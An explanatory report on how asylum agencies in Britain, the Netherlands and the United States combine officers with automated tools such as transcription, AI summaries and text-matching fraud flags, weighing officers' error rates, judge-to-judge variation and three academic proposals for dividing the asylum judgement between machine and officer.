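# Combining officers and automated analysis in asylum interviews

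## How an asylum interview becomes a decision, and where software enters

Asylum is the protection a state gives to a person who has fled persecution in another country. To get it, the person applies, tells an official what happened, and waits for a ruling on whether the account meets a legal definition. Lawyers call this procedure refugee status determination. An officer, in this report, is an official who interviews applicants or decides their claims. In some agencies one officer does both, and in others a second officer decides from the file.

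Over roughly the last ten years, governments have added software to this procedure. Programs transcribe the interview, summarize the transcript, search reports on the applicant's country, or compare the application with thousands of others, while an officer still makes the decision. Researchers use the term "hybrid intelligence" for an arrangement in which a person and a machine each do part of a judgement and can correct each other. Whether the asylum systems fit this definition, and whether they make decisions better or worse, depends a good deal on what the program produces and what the officer can do with it.

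### What the applicant must show

The 1951 Refugee Convention, a treaty that most states have joined, defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The person must also be unable to get protection from their own state or, because of that fear, unwilling to ask for it.

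"Well-founded fear" has a subjective and an objective part. The applicant must really be afraid, and conditions in the country must justify the fear. In an invented case, a woman tells the officer that police held her for two days after a street protest and have gone to her parents' house twice since she left. The officer can learn what she fears only from her. Whether a person with that history runs a real risk on return depends on conditions in her country, and other evidence can help establish those.

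Civil courts ordinarily require proof that a fact is more likely true than not. Asylum law sets a lower standard. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a one-in-ten chance of persecution can be enough. British judges speak of a "reasonable degree of likelihood" and have not put a number on it. But for claims made in Britain on or after 28 June 2022, the officer must find it more likely than not that the applicant has the characteristic they claim, such as a political opinion, and fears persecution because of it. The lower standard now applies only to the risk on return.

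This affects how much a doubt should count. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the woman's account is true, and a one-in-three chance of persecution if it is. Her risk is then about 13 per cent, which is more than one in ten, even though the officer thinks her account is probably false. Officers do not make this calculation, but it shows why she could qualify where a single low standard covers both past events and future risk. Under the split British test, she fails at the first step. Liontou, in *The Use of AI Tools in Asylum Procedures. Quo Vadis?*, describes two further rules in European Union law that favour the applicant. The state shares the burden of proof, and an applicant without hard evidence can still get the benefit of the doubt.

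The test is based on a prohibition called non-refoulement. *Refugee protection in the artificial intelligence era* (Forster, 2022) explains that a state must not send people to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing they face a real danger of persecution, torture or other serious abuse. States run asylum systems largely to avoid doing this by mistake.

### One claim, from registration to appeal

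The woman first registers with an official, who records her identity and nationality and usually asks briefly why she has come. The full interview comes later, and the Home Office's *Asylum interviews* (2025), the guidance for British officers, gives a fair idea of what it involves. Officers usually schedule two to three hours. Most interviews take place by video link, with the applicant in a government or contractor's building, and an interpreter translates if she needs one. The officer must ask open questions and give her a chance to explain anything that looks implausible or inconsistent. The Home Office makes an audio recording and a written record.

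Everyone who handles the claim afterwards, including the judge on appeal, works largely from that written record, and so does any program that processes text. If the interpreter turned "they held me" into "they charged me", the record contains a charge, and a document that doesn't mention one will later seem to contradict it.

The officer next assesses credibility, judging which parts of the account to accept as true. People who flee the police rarely have police documents to support their claim, so the officer often has little evidence beyond the account itself, which makes the interview very important. Earlier research reviewed in *Algorithmic Governance* (Warmerdam, 2025), a master's thesis on Dutch asylum officers, found that refusals in most systems rest mainly on negative credibility findings, and that mistranslation, trauma or distrust can make officers disbelieve a true account. The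 British guidance makes some allowance for this, in that an applicant's failure to mention something at interview may count against her, but not automatically.

The officer also consults country information, which consists of official or expert reports on conditions in the applicant's country, to check, for example, whether a protest took place in that city that week and whether the police there pursue people who merely attended. The officer assesses the objective half of the test mostly from this material. The officer then grants or refuses protection, and gives written reasons for a refusal so that the applicant can contest it before a court or tribunal.

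Some claims never reach an interview. British officers may skip it when the file already justifies a grant, or when the applicant's statements are so contradictory or improbable that the claim is clearly unconvincing. In the United States, an interim rule of 28 July 2026 went further by ending the right to an interview for people who apply on their own initiative rather than as a defence against deportation. It also lets officers refer some of them to immigration court without ruling on the claim. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation that opposes the rule, says it permits credibility findings from the paper form alone. Some of the software now in use looks for oddities in the text, which applicants cannot explain if nobody interviews them.

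Ozkul (2023), in *Automating Immigration and Asylum*, surveyed the tools in use across Europe, and Liontou brought part of the survey up to 2025. The Dutch government keeps a public Algorithm Register of its own systems. For the United States, ACT-IAC's *Asylum Text Analytics (ATA)*, a page from a forum of officials and technology companies, describes a tool that scans asylum forms. Together they give this picture:

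| Step | Software | Where | What it produces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Self-registration platform | Greece | An appointment for full registration | Liontou |
| Identity and origin | Name transliteration, dialect recognition, phone-data analysis | Germany | A standard spelling, a probability for each dialect, a report on the phone's contents | Ozkul |
| Document check | Recognition algorithms | Netherlands | Support for an expert's finding on whether a certificate is genuine | Algorithm Register |
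| Interview record | Speech-to-text | Italy | A transcript | Ozkul |
| Review of the interview | AI summaries | Britain (pilot) | A summary of the transcript | Liontou |
| Country information | AI search and summary | Britain (pilot) | An answer drawn from policy documents | Liontou |
| Comparison with other claims | Case Matcher | Netherlands | A ranked list of earlier cases | Ozkul |
| Fraud screening | Asylum Text Analytics | United States | A warning flag for shared wording | ACT-IAC |
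| Appeal | Text-mining triage | Netherlands (in development in 2023) | A sorting of cases among lawyers | Ozkul |

Officers can check some of these outputs far more easily than others. An officer who doubts a transcript can replay the recording, and one who doubts a search result can open the source document. But an officer who doubts the estimated probability that an applicant speaks Levantine Arabic would need a linguist to check it. Ozkul found that caseworkers were involved in every practice in the survey, though they varied in how much they did and how well they knew the process. Ozkul also notes that automated reports on phones or dialects cannot justify a refusal by themselves, but can sway an officer who relies on them too heavily.

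### Programs that look for similar accounts

Case Matcher is a search engine for old asylum files at the Dutch immigration service, the IND. According to the Algorithm Register's *Case Matcher* (2024), the officer filters the files by criteria such as nationality and year, then types search terms. The program lists the documents that contain those terms and ranks a document higher when the terms occur often and in combination. If the officer groups the results by case, the ranking also depends on the type of document, and applicants' narratives and case summaries score high. Officers may copy the legal grounds of an earlier decision, but they may not search for people by name or decide on the results alone. The stated aims are speed and equal treatment of similar cases.

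Ozkul points out that when an officer uses Case Matcher to find similar claims, the similarity can be read as a sign of a common danger in the country or as a sign that the applicant copied. The IND did not develop the program to catch fraud, and it cannot identify patterns by itself. But Warmerdam cites a 2020 study by Liodden which suggests that decision-makers easily come to suspect copying, because they tend to find a story less credible when it adds nothing to earlier ones. None of the 14 current and former Dutch officers Warmerdam interviewed explicitly brought up credibility. This is weak evidence that the program doesn't make officers more suspicious, because they may not notice such a shift in themselves, and Warmerdam collected impressions and did not compare decisions.

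US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) built Asylum Text Analytics to detect "plagiarism-based fraud" by scanning the narrative sections of asylum forms for "common language patterns". In FedScoop's *USCIS automating pre-processing of immigration cases*, the agency's technology chief also described software that flags possible fraud when applicants' stories don't align. *Automating Deportation* (2024), a report by Mijente, an advocacy group that wants such tools suspended, interprets this as comparing applicants' stories with one another. If so, an applicant can attract suspicion either by telling a story that resembles other applicants' stories or by telling one that differs from them. The consequences can go beyond losing asylum, because applicants also lose other rights when USCIS labels their applications frivolous, according to Frankel (2025) in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence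 in a Politicized Immigration World*.

Shared wording is weak evidence that someone invented a story. People who fled the same militia have similar things to report, and interpreters and lawyers reuse their own sentences. Applicants in the United States must also write in English, often without a lawyer. Refugees International's *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information* argues that a common pattern may come from someone doing their best with a form in a foreign language. Sometimes the applicant did not write the text. Newsroom America's *DHS Highlights Asylum Fraud Prosecutions, Warns Fraudsters Face Felony Charges* (2026) carries a government account of a sham immigration business whose operators filed boilerplate claims without their clients' knowledge and blocked the clients from their own online accounts. Text-matching software would be right to flag those forms,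 but the match would be evidence against the business and would not show whether any particular client had fled persecution.

The problem is worse when the base rate of invented accounts is low, because most applicants are then honest and even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 applicants invented their accounts, and that 60 per cent of those 50 share wording with someone else, as do 10 per cent of the honest applicants for innocent reasons. The program would flag 30 people who invented their accounts and 95 who were honest, so about three-quarters of those flagged would have told the truth. To calculate the real figures, USCIS would need to know how often honest narratives resemble one another, and Mijente complained in 2024 that the agency had not explained how the tool distinguishes a normal application from a fraudulent pattern.

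Mijente also warns of bias against people who write English as a second language. The evidence for this comes from education, and the finding Frankel cites on the same point concerns detectors of AI-written text, whereas the asylum tool searches for repeated passages. This evidence is a reason to test the asylum tool, but it doesn't measure that tool's bias. A letter from the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024) raised the possibility of bias by nationality, asking the government to what extent such programs flag people from countries that officers had discriminated against in the past. In December 2022, Refugees International requested data on the tool's training, use and effects, and two years later lawyers sued on its behalf to get them. At that point, the only public information about how the agency used the tool was a privacy assessment.

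### Relying on the output

Case Matcher, like most of the tools in the table, has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the machine's output has any effect. The phrase covers a wide range of behaviour, from rereading the whole file to clicking "accept". The IND states that human intervention "must be a meaningful part of the decision-making process", which is a stronger requirement and harder to verify.

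Over-reliance is following a machine's output when it is wrong, as when the summary omits the second police visit and the officer refuses the woman's claim, believing that nobody came back for her. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right, as when an officer dismisses a correct search result about arrests after the protest. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, is one cause of over-reliance, and heavy caseloads are another. Training officers to distrust a tool doesn't solve either problem by itself, because an officer who trusts it less across the board will also reject more of its correct answers.

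One officer told Warmerdam that when colleagues discuss a difficult case, the first advice nine times out of ten is to use Case Matcher, and that colleagues openly copy passages from old decisions. Others said the tool made them think harder because no earlier case fits perfectly. Some had received proper training and a few had received none. These accounts describe colleagues and habits, so they show that copying happens but not how often it leads to a wrong decision.

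Few of these arrangements are hybrid intelligence by the stricter definition, because few let the officer and the software correct each other. Case Matcher returns what the officer searched for but cannot alert the officer to a misreading of the claim. An officer who receives only a fraud flag may be unable to see why the program raised it.

### Two kinds of error, and no answer key

A wrongful refusal can send someone back to prison, torture or death, which no later ruling can undo. A wrongful grant uses public money and weakens trust in the system, but the state can often withdraw the status if the truth comes out. The low standard of proof reflects this difference. Let *p* be the probability that the applicant would come to harm if returned, *R* the loss from wrongly refusing, and *G* the loss from wrongly granting. Granting has the lower expected loss whenever *pR* is greater than (1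 − *p*)*G*, that is, whenever *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *R*). A threshold of one in ten then implies that *R* is nine times *G*. Courts do not state such a ratio, but because one error is worse than the other, a tool's overall accuracy is a poor measure of its worth. At nine to one, a program that prevents ten wrongful grants but causes two wrongful refusals does net harm, even though it reduces the number of errors.

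Counting the errors is harder still, because the truth about a claim rarely comes out. If the officer grants protection, the woman stays, and nobody learns what would have happened to her at home. If the officer refuses and she goes back, the state seldom tracks what happens to her. Even knowing that would not settle whether the refusal was right, because the legal question is about risk. A person who faced a one-in-ten risk and came through unharmed was still entitled to protection. Appeals are of limited help, because a judge who overturns a refusal gives a second opinion, often with new evidence, and applicants do not appeal against grants.

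Past decisions are a poor standard for training or testing software, because they record what officers decided, which may differ from who was in danger. Even a plain search engine can pass on old habits. One of the Dutch officers gave Warmerdam an example: if most officers refuse claims connected with the Gülen movement, whose followers Turkey prosecutes, a search for such claims will return mostly refusals, and the next officer may take them for the rule. Frankel adds that human decisions have the same defect without software, since research on American immigration courts ties outcomes more to the judge than to the facts. Evaluators can measure narrower things, such as transcription errors or whether two officers who read the same file reach the same result.

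## How often officers err without a machine

Whether a tool improves asylum decisions depends on how good the decisions are without it. Britain has unusually detailed figures on this, because the Home Office scores a sample of its own officers' work and the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has reviewed the scores in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026). Inspectors read 102 case files (48 refusals, 33 grants and 21 withdrawn claims), spent a week at each of three asylum offices, and received 262 responses to a survey of officers. Nearly three-quarters of the officers said they always or often work to an "interview-decide" model, in which the same officer interviews the claimant and decides the claim. The cases are real but not entirely machine-free, since 44 per cent of the officers had used some AI tool, most often a search engine for policy documents.

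### The five-point scale

Home Office checkers mark decisions and interviews from QS1 to QS5, according to the worst kind of error they find. A minor error would not affect the outcome. A significant error is a serious weakness or omission in the reasoning. A fail error is bad enough that the outcome "cannot necessarily be relied upon".

Work with only minor errors gets QS1 or QS2, depending on how many there are, and counts as satisfactory. One significant error makes it QS3. One fail error makes it QS4 if the checker thinks the outcome is probably correct anyway, and QS5 if the checker thinks it is probably wrong. If an officer refused the woman from the invented protest case without mentioning the police visits to her parents' house, the decision might get QS4 or QS5, depending on whether the checker thinks her claim would have failed anyway. Any fail error on special policies such as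 safeguarding and modern slavery also gets QS5, so some QS5 decisions may have the right outcome.

The Home Office wants at least 75 per cent of decisions and interviews to be satisfactory. The inspectors' analysis of its data, which covers adults' initial claims, gives these results:

| What was scored | Period | Number | Satisfactory (QS1–2) | Unsatisfactory, outcome judged correct (QS3–4) | Unsatisfactory and probably wrong (QS5) |
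|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | April 2023 – March 2024 | 998 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| Decisions | April 2024 – March 2025 | 3,069 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Decisions | November 2024 – October 2025 | 3,040 | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Interviews | November 2024 – October 2025 | 2,566 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| Second-level checks, decisions | November 2024 – October 2025 | 258 | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| Second-level checks, interviews | November 2024 – October 2025 | 133 | 45% | 47% | 8% |

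The label "outcome judged correct" is generous. In the latest year, 18 per cent of decisions were rated QS4, which means the checker found an error serious enough to put the outcome in doubt but judged that the officer had probably got it right. QS4 and QS5 decisions, which all contain at least one fail error, together made up nearly a quarter of the total. The Home Office now counts everything from QS1 to QS4 as "correct" in its published statistics, according to the commentary *A quick one from me on the stats*. On the inspectors' figures, that would make 94 per cent of decisions correct.

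### How far to trust the scores

The sample had about 3,000 decisions, so chance would move the 54 per cent figure by only about two percentage points either way. The counting and marking are more open to doubt. The Home Office calculated that 62 per cent of decisions were satisfactory in the same twelve months, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Some of the gap may come from Liverpool and Solihull, whose entries the inspectors left out because the data mixed adults with children. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) reports that 42 per cent of decisions sampled for the year to May 2025 had significant or fail errors, which leaves 58 per cent satisfactory.

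The second-level checks are harder to interpret. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the work of technical specialists, the experienced staff who assess officers' interviews and decisions. Only 98 of the 258 checks on decisions, or 38 per cent, were satisfactory. The inspectors' text describes these checks as assessing the specialists' performance. If so, senior caseworkers found serious fault with most of the marking, and the 54 per cent figure from the routine checks may be too high or too low. But the inspectors' annex sorts the results under labels such as "unsatisfactory but outcome correct", which make more sense if the senior caseworkers were marking officers' decisions. In that case, they passed 38 per cent of decisions, compared with 54 per cent in the routine checks. That gap is too big to be due to chance, although the senior caseworkers may have looked at more doubtful cases.

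Either way, the marks for reasoning look unreliable, and routine checkers may well be too lenient. The two levels of checking give similar shares of probably wrong decisions, 6 and 7 per cent, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two checkers could each fail 6 per cent of the same set of decisions without failing any of the same ones. To find out how reliable the marks are, the Home Office would need to have two people mark the same decisions independently and count how often they agree. Some offices were not doing the second-level checks at all.

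Appeal results suggest that 6 per cent is too low. *A quick one from me on the stats* calls it "unrealistically generous" because judges allow 39 per cent of the appeals they decide. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the 6 per cent covers all decisions, including grants, and the 39 per cent covers only refusals on which a judge ruled. But the appeal figures can be roughly converted into a share of all decisions. Lenegan (2026), in *Regular procedure*, counts 26,067 asylum appeals that ended in 2025. Judges decided 14,117 of them and allowed 39.5 per cent, which is 21 per cent of all the appeals that ended. Another 31 per cent ended in withdrawal, mostly because the Home Office had withdrawn its own refusal. According to the National Audit Office, about 68 per cent of refused applicants appeal. EIN, an immigration-law information service, reports a grant rate of 48 per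 cent before a recent fall to 38. If half of initial decisions are refusals, which fits the earlier rate, judges overturn about 7 per cent of all initial decisions. Adding the withdrawals brings the total to about 18 per cent.

This calculation mixes different years, and some of the refusals were reasonable on the evidence the officer had. But in 2024, a Home Office unit that reviews refusals before the hearing made 74 per cent of its withdrawals because the decision was incorrect or partly flawed. The 6 per cent is also supposed to include wrongful grants, which never reach a judge.

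The one check aimed at grants produced a much worse figure. In August and September 2025 a central Home Office team sampled 47 of 348 grants and found that 37 of them, or 79 per cent, lacked sufficient evidence for a decision. The inspectors warn that this was one limited exercise, but they still go too far in calling these grants "likely to be incorrect". Insufficient evidence on file shows that the officer had not established the claim, and the applicant may still be a refugee. Some of the gaps may also reflect poor record-keeping, because the inspectors separately found that many claims handled under a streamlined process had no note explaining the decision. (The Home Office replied that its case system held the reasons elsewhere.) Still, if anything like 79 per cent of grants rest on too little evidence, the routine checks are missing many of them.

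### Same court, different judges

All of these figures depend on somebody's opinion of the right decision. Comparing adjudicators with one another partly avoids this problem. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed American asylum decisions at four levels, including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68 per cent. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another.

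If clerks assign cases at random and each judge hears many, the two judges receive roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims. They would then disagree about at least 83 per cent of them. Whenever two judges disagree on a claim that has one right answer, one of them is wrong. So if *g*₁ and *g*₂ are their grant rates and *e*₁ and *e*₂ their error rates,

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ |*g*₁ − *g*₂|.

For the Miami pair, the error rates add up to at least 83 points, so at least one judge must be wrong in more than 41 per cent of these cases. This calculation doesn't require knowing which applicants were telling the truth. But the inequality gives only a minimum, because two judges with identical grant rates could still be granting asylum to the wrong people.

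Asylum law leaves room for judgement, so some claims have no single right answer. Such borderline claims could explain a gap of ten or twenty points between reasonable judges, but they could explain an 83-point gap only if nearly every Colombian claim in Miami were borderline. These two judges are an extreme pair, but half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50 per cent above or below the court's average.

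Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that grant rates varied with the judge's gender and earlier career, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer. The lawyer's effect is the hardest to interpret, because good lawyers may choose strong cases. A later study, *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, used machine learning to predict how American judges would rule, and presents its success as a further sign of unfairness. I am more cautious about that inference, since rulings can be predictable for good reasons, as when an applicant comes from a country in civil war.

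The sources here include no published British study of this kind, but British asylum offices work in different ways. The inspectors found that some banned follow-up interviews, and that one regularly used the streamlined grant process while another never did.

If a tool pulled every Miami judge towards the court's average, the judges would disagree less, but the average could still be wrong. This matters because variation is often the first argument for software, which can apply the same procedure to every file. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues themselves rejected quotas and recommended better training and more independent appeals. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a reply by the legal scholar Stephen Legomsky, who agreed that the disparities were dramatic but cautioned against drastic responses.

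### What goes wrong in the interview

Many errors in British asylum decisions start in the interview. *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026) is an audit by UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, of interviews and files from late 2024 and early 2025 (summary reproduced in EIN's *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements*). In 19 of 60 interviews, the full basis of the claim was still unclear at the end. In 27, the officer left doubts about credibility unresolved, and in 17 of those the Home Office decided the claim without another interview. Some officers refused claims over doubts they had never raised with the applicant. UNHCR concluded that there was a real risk of both wrongful refusals and wrongful grants.

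Lack of time is part of the explanation. In 2023 the Home Office introduced a two-hour interview, with an optional extra half-hour if a technical specialist approved. It told the inspectors that since November 2024 officers have had at least two and a half hours, and up to three where necessary. But more than 80 per cent of the officers who gave an opinion in the survey said that two hours was too short, and inspectors found files in which officers had asked applicants to limit their answers. Short interviews also save less time than they seem to. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 18 per cent of completed interviews needed another one, compared with 2 per cent at the time of the 2021 inspection, when there was no limit. The limit doesn't fully explain this increase, because the rules on repeat interviews also changed, and in February 2025 up to three-quarters of one type of repeat interview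 resulted from poor practice by the officer in the first interview.

Officers also make assumptions about how truthful people remember and behave. Lenegan notes that inconsistent details are a common reason for refusal. Officers who refuse on this ground assume that someone who lived through an event will describe it the same way each time. But an applicant gives a brief account at registration and a full one much later, often through different interpreters. At the end of 2025, more than half of the people in the British backlog had been waiting over six months. UNHCR found interpreting problems in half of the interviews it observed, including interpreters who summarised answers instead of translating them in full.

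A contradiction is evidence of lying only if liars contradict themselves more often than honest people do. In a hypothetical case, an officer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an account is true. If 60 per cent of invented accounts and 50 per cent of true ones contain a contradiction, finding a contradiction should lower the officer's estimate only to 66 per cent. An officer who treats a contradiction as decisive is assuming that honest people hardly ever contradict themselves.

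Demeanour is not a reliable guide either, because people generally do little better than chance at detecting lies from someone's manner. An officer's manner can also affect the evidence. The Helen Bamber Foundation (2022), a charity that works with survivors of torture and trafficking, cites an earlier inspection in which caseworkers were openly sceptical in interviews and responded badly to sensitive disclosures. An applicant who meets this reaction may say less, and the officer may then count the missing detail against her. The charity adds that pressure for quick decisions makes officers more likely to rely on faulty assumptions. This research describes how officers behave but does not measure how many truthful applicants they disbelieve.

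### Is a machine the remedy?

One argument for software is that it need not be very good to improve on this record. Another is that efforts to improve officers' work keep failing. An earlier UNHCR audit found that many British interviews were poorly prepared and did not establish the facts. Lenegan describes a 2019 review of more than 50 publications over fifteen years, which found that the Home Office consistently failed to carry out recommendations. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration complained in *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023* that the department repeatedly accepts recommendations and does not deliver them. It has accepted all three recommendations from 2026, according to EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*.

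Staff turnover makes training especially hard to sustain, whereas an agency can keep the same software when its staff leave. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 Home Office officers left, typically after about 11 months, an annual rate of 42 per cent. The National Audit Office puts the rate for 2024–25 at almost 35 per cent. Managers told it that new staff take about seven months to become fully effective, so an officer who leaves at 11 months has been fully effective for about four months.

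Officers have done better without AI. Between July 2019 and December 2020, they met the 75 per cent target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. The later decline followed choices that the Home Office could reverse. In 2023 it quickly recruited more than 800 officers without testing them for the skills the job requires, and 44 per cent of the officers in the 2025 survey had received no mentoring. Scores have been rising again since then. The department has tightened recruitment and begun targeted coaching, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement these measures caused.

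Officers also rarely learn how their decisions turned out. Since the Home Office moved to a new case system, it has been unable to give its offices data on appeal outcomes, and the National Audit Office found no formal method for learning from the appeals that applicants win. Without this feedback, the Home Office would also struggle to tell whether a software tool was reducing the number of refusals that judges overturn.

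More officer time looks affordable compared with what the Home Office spends on housing and supporting asylum seekers. The National Audit Office estimates that in 2024–25 the department spent about £367 million on asylum casework and £3.4 billion on accommodation and support. Spending a tenth more on casework would cost about £37 million, and would pay for itself if better first decisions cut spending on accommodation and support by just over 1 per cent. Better decisions might achieve this by preventing appeals, of which 80,333 were pending at the end of 2025. But longer interviews could also lengthen the queue for a first decision, and the state houses many of the people waiting. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

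How much a program could help also depends on the kind of error. A program that reads the transcript could point out a contradiction while the officer still has time to ask about it, which might have helped in some of UNHCR's 27 interviews. But if the officer never asks why the police came back to the house, no summary of the transcript can supply the answer. The Home Office's semi-scripted interview guides, a much simpler aid, give reason for caution. More than 80 per cent of surveyed officers found them helpful, especially for filling gaps in their training, but judging by the files, officers who used them were not always listening to the applicant.

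This evidence supports more time, training and feedback for officers more strongly than it supports software, because those remedies address known causes of the errors and British officers have come close to the target before. The best argument for software is that the Home Office may never sustain those remedies. A fair trial of any tool would compare officers who use it with officers given longer interviews and coaching at the same cost, because almost any help would look good when compared with today's rushed interviews.

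## Proposals for dividing the judgement between machine and officer

A program could point out contradictions during the interview, compare the applicant's account with country reports, or estimate how much danger she would face if returned. Researchers disagree about which of these jobs a machine should do. McNamara and Tikka's *Well-Founded Fear of Algorithms or Algorithms of Well-Founded Fear?* (2023) examines a pairing in which machine and officer supervise each other. Kinchin and Mougouei's *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination?* (2022) proposes first changing the legal test that the officer applies. Barale's *Human-Centered Computing in Legal NLP* (2022) proposes text-analysis software that organises material for the officer and never recommends an outcome.

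None of the three works reports a trial in real asylum interviews, so the designs are easiest to compare by applying each to the same claim. The claim used here is that of the woman in the invented protest case. In this example her account is true, but three things go wrong. The interpreter turns "they held me" into "they charged me". The most prominent report on the protest repeats a government statement that police arrested nobody. The woman smiles while describing her cell, which the officer takes as a sign that she is lying.

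The designs would divide her claim roughly like this:

| Question | McNamara and Tikka | Kinchin and Mougouei | Barale |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she say? | Officer and program check each other | Program extracts details, officer checks them | Program summarises, officer checks |
| Did police hold her? | Officer, whom the program can challenge | Officer, using support the program finds | Officer, with similar past cases to hand |
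| Is she afraid? | Officer, whom the program can challenge | Nobody asks | Officer alone |
| Is her country dangerous for her? | Officer and program check each other | Program searches reports, officer weighs them | Program sets her claim beside reports, officer weighs them |
| Does she get asylum? | Officer, whom the program can challenge | Officer | Officer, with no recommendation |

### Supervision in both directions

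McNamara and Tikka examine a form of hybrid intelligence in which the person and the machine supervise each other, whereas most designs for decision software only have the person supervise the machine. They consider how this could help both applicants and officials, and use hypothetical asylum interviews to explore how it would handle the requirement of a well-founded fear.

In the protest case, the program might detect that the registration form mentions detention while the transcript mentions a charge. If it alerts the officer during the interview, the woman can clear up the mistake in a minute. The program might also remind the officer that people sometimes smile when they talk about traumatic events. The officer can tell the program to disregard the government statement.

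Having the program supervise the officer works only if the two tend to miss different errors. Suppose the officer misses 30 per cent of errors and the program misses 20 per cent. If they miss errors independently, only 6 per cent get past both. But if the program misses only errors that the officer also misses, 20 per cent get through. The government statement is the most likely to get past both, because both may rely on the same report. The design also needs a rule for disagreements. The program is only an adviser if the officer can dismiss every warning; otherwise it has a share in the verdict.

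Arvidsson and Noll, researchers at the University of Gothenburg, tried to build the half of this design in which the machine monitors the officer. *The Human in the Feedback Loop* (Kinchin, 2024) describes their attempt to use a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees, to alert officers when a case resembled earlier ones with a high risk of gender discrimination. The project failed. To select and prepare the data, the researchers had to rely on explanations from the Migration Agency, which had written the decisions they were trying to scrutinise. This is one project, but any agency that wants a machine to supervise its officers will have the same difficulty finding a standard that its officers didn't set.

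McNamara and Tikka see some promise in machine learning as a way to reduce bias, but they worry that it changes how the system represents the applicant. They develop the idea of an "ID entity", a term from biometrics researchers and ethnographers for, roughly, the version of a person that identification technology produces. In the protest case, the program might label the woman "demonstrator, criminal charge, no arrest on record". The officer would then plan the interview around that description, and the woman would have to account for a charge she never mentioned. The officer might remain suspicious even after the word was corrected.

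Paper files can distort people in the same way, so this is partly an objection to bureaucracy in general. Software makes the distortion worse if several systems copy the label before anyone notices the mistake. The objection therefore applies even when a program gives only modest help with the record, but it is a reason to let applicants see and correct what the program has written about them, not to rule out such help.

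### Taking fear out of the test

Kinchin and Mougouei propose dropping the subjective half of the well-founded-fear test and keeping only the objective half. They argue that AI will not benefit refugees without this change.

Much of their argument is about how officers judge fear and credibility, not about computers. Someone in real danger can lose their case for not seeming afraid, and they cite a Canadian court's remark that the refugee definition is not "designed to exclude brave or simply stupid persons". Officers cannot observe fear directly, so they look at whether the account is detailed, consistent and plausible. These are poor indicators because memory is unreliable. In one study, researchers interviewed refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice and found that discrepancies, mostly in peripheral details, were common even when there was no obvious reason for them. One man first said that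 military police had "slapped around" his group, and later that the police had "badly beaten" them.

A program trained on officers' decisions would learn the officers' assumptions. Kinchin and Mougouei add that a person can at least stop and question an assumption, whereas an algorithm applies it. They also expect little from software that reads faces. In a test they cite, a commercial program rated Black basketball players as angrier than other players at every level of smile.

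Under one proposal, the applicant's fear would no longer count in the decision, and a machine could help a good deal with the evidence. Law firms already use programs that learn from lawyers which documents are relevant to a case. A similar program could pull names, dates and places from the applicant's forms and testimony, then search country information for anything that supports them. The officer would have more facts to work with and so more responsibility for resolving inconsistencies, which could shift some of the burden of proof away from the applicant.

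Another proposal is to test software for bias by changing one irrelevant characteristic at a time and counting how often the output changes. This test is harder to apply in asylum cases than in hiring. If the output changes when testers change an applicant from a woman to a man, the program may be biased, or police in her country may really treat detained women differently from men.

In the protest case, the smile no longer matters as evidence of fear, but the mistranslation does more damage. The program extracts "charged" as a fact, searches for a charge and finds none. The officer might then ask the applicant about it and discover the error, or might conclude that the record contradicts her. Kinchin and Mougouei recognise a related danger that officers will come to expect corroboration once a machine can search for it quickly, although the law generally does not require it when testimony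 is credible.

The government statement would also be a problem. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), drawing on the use of AI in Myanmar and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, warns about systems that take in government propaganda as crisis data. Those examples come from humanitarian aid, but the risk may well be greater in asylum, where the government that issued the statement is often the alleged persecutor.

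The main weakness of the proposal is that removing fear from the test would not remove the need to judge credibility. The officer would still have to decide whether police held the woman, and the research on memory and trauma mostly concerns how people recall events. Kinchin and Mougouei point out that states already ignore subjective fear when they recognise large groups on the basis of conditions in their country, but in those cases the danger is general, so what happened to each person matters much less. The woman is at risk because of what happened to her. Their claim that AI can help only after the law changes is also too strong, since a program that catches the mistranslation helps her under either test.

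### Support without a recommendation

Barale's proposal leaves the legal test unchanged and limits the machine to searching documents, finding similar past cases, summarising files and comparing the features of a claim with country reports. The project uses about 20,000 Canadian first-instance decisions from a 25-year period. Barale plans to break legal reasoning into steps that both people and programs can follow, build prototypes, and show them to about ten lawyers, judges and caseworkers. Barale would judge the system by its accuracy, legal relevance, ease of use and respect for refugees' dignity. The system is meant to benefit applicants, but they are not among the people Barale plans to interview.

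One risk Barale names is that officers will refuse someone who would have got protection without the tool. This is a useful standard because evaluators can apply it without knowing whether any claim is true. They could give the same files to officers with and without the software, see which grants turn into refusals, and read those files closely.

In the protest case, the program finds earlier claims by detained demonstrators, sets out the country reports and summarises the interview. The summary repeats the word "charged". Barale says people must review summaries very carefully, but an officer who has to check every line against the transcript saves little time. The design also leaves the officer free to hold the applicant's smile against her.

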